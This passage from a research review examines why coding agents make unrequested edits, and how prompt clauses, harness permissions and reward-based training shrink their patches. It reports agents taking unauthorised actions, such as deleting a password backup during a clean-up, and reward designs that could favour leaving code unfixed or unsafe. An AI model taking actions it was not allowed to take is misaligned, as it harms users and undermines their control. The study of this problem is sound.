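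The researchers then estimated how refactoring related to whether a patch compiled (could be turned into a runnable program) and whether it passed the tests. An odds ratio below 1 means success was less likely.

| Refactoring in the patch | Patches | Odds ratio for compiling | Odds ratio for passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 791 | 0.42 | 1.09 (not significant) |
| Method level, such as adding a parameter | 312 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
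| Removal, such as dropping a parameter | 114 | 2.50 | 4.56 |

For example, if 80% of similar patches without refactoring compile, their odds of compiling are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.42 gives odds of 1.68 to 1, or about a 63% chance.

The examples in the last row's category are removals of parameters and annotations (labels attached to code). This is different from deleting dead code, meaning code that the program never uses, so the row is not evidence for doing that.

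These figures don't prove that refactoring caused the result. In one case, the task was to let a class in the library Jackson update an existing object, which required a method with a third input. The successful patches added a three-input version and kept the old one. A failed patch added the third input to the old method instead, so the two-input version that Java required no longer existed and the code didn't compile. The tool counted this as a refactoring, but it was a bad attempt at the requested change, and deleting it would not have left a correct fix.

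Agents may also restructure more when they are struggling, and remove things when they understand the code well. Tian and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, model and patch size, but these adjustments can't account for every difference. Because up to 36 patches address the same issue, a few unusual issues could strongly affect the results.

They came closer to testing cause by having a model remove or repair refactorings it classified as unnecessary or unsafe. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of treated patches that compiled rose from 19% to 47%, and 16 of 370 went from failing to passing all the tests. But the model may also have corrected other errors while rewriting the patches. A fairer comparison would have the same model revise the same patches without advice about refactoring.

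About 11% to 15% of all the agents' patches contain an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. The paper also misstates this share as 50% to 71%, which is the share among only the patches with refactorings. No large-scale human check confirmed the models' judgments behind these figures.

### Four questions to ask about an addition

Four questions help decide whether an addition is worth making. The answers below assume the addition goes into existing code. A null check tests whether a value is missing before the program uses it.

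| Question | Added sort | Added null check | Added test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change observable behaviour? | Yes, unless the items are already in order | Yes, when a value is missing | No |
| Could a caller depend on the old behaviour? | Yes, on the order | Yes, on the error | No |
| Is it easy to see and undo? | Only until callers rely on it | Easy to overlook in a large patch | Usually |
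| Would asking cost less than a wrong guess? | Usually | Depends on what the check does | Rarely |

An agent should ask before adding an unrequested sort to an existing function. If nobody can answer, it can keep the existing order and mention sorting in its summary. A sort is much less risky in a new function with no callers, especially if the docstring states the order.

Whether the agent should add the null check unasked depends on what the check does when the value is missing. If a function that calculates an invoice returns 0 for a missing order, it hides the fault from its caller, so the agent should ask before adding the check. If the function stops with the message "order is missing", the fault is still visible and easier to diagnose. This still carries a small risk, because a caller that handles the original type of error might not handle the new one. Existing tests may not reveal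 either problem. Dipongkor and colleagues found that tests did not execute 62.5% of the `if` lines that agents added in Python, and more than 80% of the lines in error-handling blocks in both languages.

A test is usually worth adding without asking if it is short, runs the changed code and checks something the request requires. For example, a test for `skip_blank` should check that blank names are removed and the others keep their order, not that the output is alphabetical.

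## Can instructions or training prevent unrequested additions?

Instructions and training can both make a model's edits much smaller, but neither reliably stops unrequested additions. When models repaired single functions, adding one clause to the prompt cut excess editing by about a third. Training small models with a penalty for large edits also worked well. Nearly all of this evidence is about edit size, which only roughly indicates whether a model has added a sort or some other harmful step.

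### One clause in the prompt

Zhu and colleagues repeated their repair experiment with a preservation instruction. They added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request to fix and complete the function, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Both versions told the model not to change the function's signature, default values or docstring.

The table shows the average over all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, and some individual results. Excess edit distance is how much more code a model changed than the smallest repair required.

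| Model | Excess without the clause | Excess with it | Passed without it | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.8% | 93.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |

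The excess fell in all 50 combinations, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them, by 2.3 percentage points on average. If a model only inserts code into a function of average length, the change in the average excess is a drop from about 27 surplus tokens to 17. The clause helps, but two thirds of the excess remains.

Added complexity, which counts extra branches and loops, fell by 26.6% on average. Without reasoning, however, it rose from 0.08 to 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 1.56 to 1.72 for GPT-5.4, even though both models changed fewer tokens.

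The higher pass rate suggests that some of the extra changes had been causing repairs to fail. But the clause also gives the model a hint that most of the function is correct. That was true of all 400 functions in the experiment, but it would be false for a function that needs rewriting.

Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B:

| Added instruction | Passed the tests | Excess edit distance |
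|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within a budget of three edited lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The pass rates are too close to rank the wordings by correctness, since two percentage points is only eight functions. The wordings differ much more in how much excess code they left, and the fixed budget left the least. But no fault in this experiment needed changes to more than two lines. A programmer with a real bug rarely knows how many lines the repair will take, so a fixed budget is harder to use in practice.

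### Do instructions work on larger tasks?

The results of *Precise Debugging Benchmark* suggest that asking a model for minimal edits can reduce unnecessary changes but doesn't reliably prevent them. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a precision of 71.4% with this instruction, and in a separate comparison on a smaller sample, its precision fell by 40 percentage points without it. The instruction also helped GPT-5.1-Codex considerably, but that model started from a much lower level. Even with the instruction, most of the lines changed by GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, the two least precise of the nine models, were unnecessary.

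Letting a model test and revise its work was less effective than the instruction. On 500 of the programs, models could make up to three attempts, and in some runs they could see the tests and error messages. They repaired more programs, but their precision mostly stayed the same or fell. Claude Code, which could run the tests, reached only about 50% precision.

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) provide the most pessimistic evidence for whole repositories in *Refine After Generation*. They collected results from 28 coding systems on SWE-bench Verified and checked whether each system's prompt asked for small patches. They compared the successful patches with the developers' patches by size, measured as lines added plus lines deleted.

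| Request for small patches in the system's prompt | Average size compared with the developer's patch |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 209% larger |
| Implicit | 50% larger |
| None | 191% larger |

Luo and colleagues conclude that an explicit request barely affects patch size. However, the 28 systems also used different models and tools, and only some revised their patches many times. Some developers may have added the request because their systems wrote very long patches. The comparison therefore can't show how adding or dropping the request would affect a single system, and Luo and colleagues themselves describe their results as associations.

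Task size could explain part of the difference from Zhu and colleagues' result. A model editing a single function can see all the code it is supposed to preserve. An agent working in a repository first has to find the code to change, the fix may involve several files, and the request for a small patch may be one sentence in a very long prompt.

Gloaguen and colleagues' study of outdated bug reports suggests that size is not the main explanation. Agents in the study worked on whole repositories, yet the wording of their instructions still had a large effect on how often they left correct code alone.

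Instructions sometimes fail on small tasks too. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) added the words "with the minimal change" to prompts asking DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, to fix real bugs, each in a single Java file. The average size of a successful edit rose slightly, from 143 to 149 characters. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a similar sentence to prompts for repairing Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. The share of repairs that passed fell from 69.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4 but rose from 56.7% to 68.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These are old or small models, and current ones probably follow such instructions better. Still, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as task size.

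Luo and colleagues also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the finished patches of four coding systems more concise. The patches of one system, SWE-agent, shrank from 691% larger than the developers' to 42% larger, but the number of tasks they solved fell from 333 to 303 out of 500. Across the four systems, the number of solved tasks fell from 1,300 to 1,158, or about 11%. So a prompt can shrink patches for whole repositories, but in this experiment the model also removed or damaged code that some fixes needed.

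### Instructions and permissions in the harness

The user need not type a preservation instruction every time, because the harness can include it in every session. Harness developers can also enforce a rule in software. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They compared the April and July 2026 versions of eight of these harnesses and found that developers were moving rules about behaviour from the prompt into configuration settings.

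A permission setting can be more dependable than an instruction in the prompt, which a model may disregard. For example, a setting can block an agent from deleting files. But a setting that allows the agent to edit a file allows it to add an unrequested sorting step as well as the line that was needed.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem, in which agents take actions the user never authorised, such as deleting a backup of passwords during a clean-up. They gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. Removing that statement raised the share of runs with unauthorised actions from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

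The effect is probably smaller in general. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks, such as prompt style and the number of distracting files, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

The harness made a larger difference than the statement. On the full set of 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of its runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% of its completed runs in OpenHands, which, according to Qu and colleagues, asks before it continues. The harness seems to matter less for unneeded code, whose share hardly changed when Goel and colleagues ran the same models in other harnesses. Asking for permission can prevent a deletion, but a check added inside a requested edit doesn't trigger a separate question.

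### A reward for small repairs

Training could teach a model to make small edits without being asked. Zhu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They prepared 4,141 programs, each with one to ten automatically inserted faults, and had the model repair them.

Their most successful method was reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 repairs of the same program, and each gets a reward. Training then makes repairs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward is:

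- −0.2 if the repair fails the tests
- 0.1 − e if it passes, where e is its excess edit distance

| Repair | Reward |
|---|---|
| Passes, e = 0 | 0.10 |
| Passes, e = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Passes, e = 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Passes, e = 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Fails | −0.20 |

If e is above 0.3, a correct repair gets a lower reward than a failed one. The model would then get a higher reward for returning the faulty program unchanged than for fixing it with a large rewrite.

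The penalty for an added sort is smaller in longer functions. If a model repairs the index in a one-line function but also adds a sort, as in `return sorted(names)[0]`, it gets the same reward as for a failure. In a 110-token function, the same repair and sort get about 0.07 out of a maximum of 0.10. This reward mainly discourages large rewrites, and a test that checks the order would discourage an added sort much more.

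### Which kind of training works best?

Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the smallest correct repair of each program. In a variation, it wrote eight repairs itself and learned from the three smallest that passed. In preference training, it learned to favour its smallest passing repair over its largest.

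They tested each version of the model on the kinds of fault from its training and on 20 new kinds, such as `min` in place of `max`. They also measured its general programming skill on LiveCodeBench, a separate set of problems, where the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, unfamiliar faults | Excess, unfamiliar faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
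| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning was by far the best method on familiar faults but by far the worst on unfamiliar ones. The model had probably learned to find and reverse the faults on the training list, which helps little with others. It also lost nearly half of its general programming skill. Its tiny excess on unfamiliar faults is misleading because the average includes only repairs that passed, and most of its repairs failed.

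Reinforcement learning had almost the same pass rate on unfamiliar faults as the two remaining methods, with about half the excess and no loss of general skill. It had the advantage of 16 attempts per program, compared with eight for the other two. But when Zhu and colleagues reduced it to eight, its pass rate was still 76.3%, with an excess of only 0.030.

Another version of the experiment, with exactly one fault in each program, included the untrained model, which passed on 74.5% of the programs with an excess of 0.089. After reinforcement learning, the model passed on 75.3% with an excess of 0.024. Preference training lowered the excess further, to 0.013, but the model passed on only 64.0%, so the method with the smallest edits isn't necessarily the best.

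Zhu and colleagues obtained nearly the same result by training only a small set of added parameters and leaving the model's original ones unchanged. They conclude that making minimal edits is a preference rather than a new skill. This is consistent with the strong effect of a single clause in the prompt.

The behaviour also carried over to real bugs in Java, although the model had trained on artificial faults in Python. On bugs that developers had fixed within a single method, the average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, and the pass rate barely changed (7.4% before training and 7.0% after). A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with the excess falling from 0.105 to 0.074. Both models repaired few of the bugs, so these averages depend on a small number of cases.

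### Rewarding only correct code makes edits larger

To measure the penalty's effect, Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for passing the tests but no penalty for large edits. Without the penalty, the excess on unfamiliar faults was 0.189 instead of 0.050, and the pass rate was 73.5% instead of 78.2%. The penalty didn't reduce correctness in this experiment and may have improved it.

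Ke and colleagues tracked the size of edits during this kind of training. As models learned to pass more tests, they rewrote more of each program. This is direct evidence that rewards based only on tests can teach models, at least small ones, to over-edit.

Their remedy, PRepair, has two stages. First, the model creates its own training material by inserting bugs into correct programs. It writes 32 faulty versions of each program, and the software keeps the four that differ most from one another and discards any that still pass the tests. Then the model learns to repair them by reinforcement learning, with this reward:

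- 0 if the repair is incorrect
- 1 − βP if it is correct

P is between 0 and 1 and is higher for repairs that change more than the other correct attempts at the same program. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best setting for Python, β was 0.05, so every correct repair had a reward of at least 0.95. A correct repair can never get a lower reward than a failed one, as it could with the reward that Zhu and colleagues used. The penalty applied only if at least 80% of the attempts at a program were correct, so on hard programs the model was trained only to find a repair that worked.

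The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A "small" repair is correct and changes no more lines than the reference repair.

| Version | Python: correct | Python: correct and small | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Untrained, with a request for minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained on correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
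| PRepair | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

In Verilog, training on correctness alone raised the share of correct repairs by 11 percentage points, but the share that were also small fell by more than three quarters. With PRepair, nearly every correct repair was small. That result may be too optimistic, because the Verilog training and test programs came from the same dataset and models had inserted the bugs in both. The Python test is more convincing because people wrote its bugs.

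One of the Python functions rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. In the faulty version, the instructions for rounding up and rounding down were swapped. The model trained with PRepair swapped them back. The model trained on correctness alone rewrote the function and dropped the separate handling of negative numbers, so its version turns −14.5 into −14.

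### Giving more weight to code that should stay

PAFT, the method developed by Yang and colleagues, is a modified form of supervised fine-tuning. Software compares the faulty program with the corrected one and marks the tokens that are the same in both. During training, a mistake on one of these tokens counts twice as much as a mistake on a changed token, so the model has a stronger incentive to copy the code that should stay.

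Yang and colleagues trained three small models on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs and tested them on real Java bugs. These are the results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B:

| Version | Passed the tests | Average edit, in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8% | 143 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.1% | 94 |
| PAFT without the extra weight | 8.3% | 111 |
| PAFT with double weight | 10.1% | 81 |
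| PAFT with quadruple weight | 8.2% | 107 |

PAFT without the extra weight still differs from ordinary fine-tuning, because it trains on the prompt and orders the examples by the size of the change. Comparing the third and fourth rows is therefore the fairest test of the weighting, which improved both correctness and the size of the changes. The averages in the last column cover only successful repairs, and each version repaired a somewhat different set of bugs, so small differences there mean little.

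Quadruple weight probably did worse because the model learned too little from the fix. If a corrected program has 20 tokens and only one is new, that token gets 5% of the total weight when all tokens are weighted equally. Its share falls to 2.6% when the other 19 have double weight, and to 1.3% when they have quadruple weight.

One of the bugs shows the kind of addition this training can prevent. A loop was supposed to skip an option and go on to the next, but it stopped because the code used `break` instead of `continue`. Before fine-tuning, the model rewrote the surrounding code, and its patch failed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model fixed the loop but also added a check for missing or empty values, while after PAFT it only changed `break` to `continue`.

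### Removing unneeded changes from the training examples

Real code changes often combine a bug fix with unrelated clean-up. A model trained to reproduce the whole change may learn to make unrelated edits too. Removing those edits from the training examples could prevent this.

Luo and colleagues built examples of this kind for a slightly different purpose, to train a tool that shortens patches from other systems. Each example pairs a larger patch with a smaller one that fixes the same problem. In 533 examples, the larger patch combined a real bug fix with other changes, and the smaller one was the fix alone. In most of the others, the larger patch was a developer's patch that a language model had deliberately lengthened. Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to turn the larger patch into the smaller one. *TRIM* (2026) also shortens patches from other systems, by searching for the smallest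 set of an agent's changes that still works.

The table gives averages for patches from four coding systems, each with 500 tasks:

| Version | Tasks solved | Size compared with the developers' patches |
|---|---|---|
| Original patches | 325 | 242% larger |
| Shortened by the untrained model | 293 | 37% larger |
| After training on the examples | 276 | 15% larger |
| After preference training as well | 332 | 4% larger |

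Training on the cleaned examples alone made the patches shorter but lost more working fixes than the untrained model did. Adding preference training solved this. Luo and colleagues say it taught the model not to cut too much. That is doubtful, because the rejected patches in this stage were larger than the developers', not patches that left too much out. The preferred patches were the developers' own, so the model may instead have become better at writing correct fixes.

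The final average of 332 also doesn't show that the trained model broke 93 of the 1,300 patches that had worked, or about 7%. It fixed 121 failing patches, but a developer who already has a working patch would care more about the ones it broke.

### Could a model learn to change too little?

A reward for small edits can discourage necessary code if no test checks for it. Suppose a model has to fix the sorting in a function that displays visitors' comments on a web page, and the tests don't check whether the function escapes the comments. Under the reward that Zhu and colleagues used, a repair that fixes only the sorting would score 0.10. A repair that also escapes the comments, with an excess of 0.05, would score 0.05. Training would favour the unsafe version. PRepair's reward would also favour it, but by a smaller margin.

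The experiments so far were unlikely to reveal this problem. Zhu and colleagues created their data by inserting faults into correct programs, so the ideal repair never needs anything new. When a small edit is nearly always the correct one, a model can't lose much by learning to make small edits. Even a reward based only on the size of the edit produced a pass rate of 77.5%, almost as high as with the full reward.

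There is better evidence that pushing a model too hard toward small edits reduces the share of correct repairs. When Ke and colleagues raised β from 0.05 to 0.25, the share of correct Python repairs fell from 91.2% to 88.8%. Yang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they doubled their weight again, and Zhu and colleagues saw one when they used preference training on programs with one fault.

Strict prompts may have the same effect. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) compared ways of repairing the files that configure servers and networks. A prompt that made the model list its changes in a fixed format produced the smallest patches but had a success rate of only 32% to 42%. When software checked each repair and returned the errors to the model, the patches were slightly larger and the success rate was 68% to 92%. The restriction may not be the only reason for the gap, because the second approach also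 gave the model feedback on its errors.

A reward could instead penalise unintended changes in behaviour. In experiments with inserted faults, researchers have the original correct program, so they could run it and the repaired version on the same inputs and lower the reward for every difference in behaviour. The penalty for an added sort would be the same in a long function as in a short one, and there would be no penalty for renaming a variable. But if the original function didn't escape its comments, this reward would penalise a model for adding that protection. Somebody would still have to decide which new behaviour is welcome and write tests for it.
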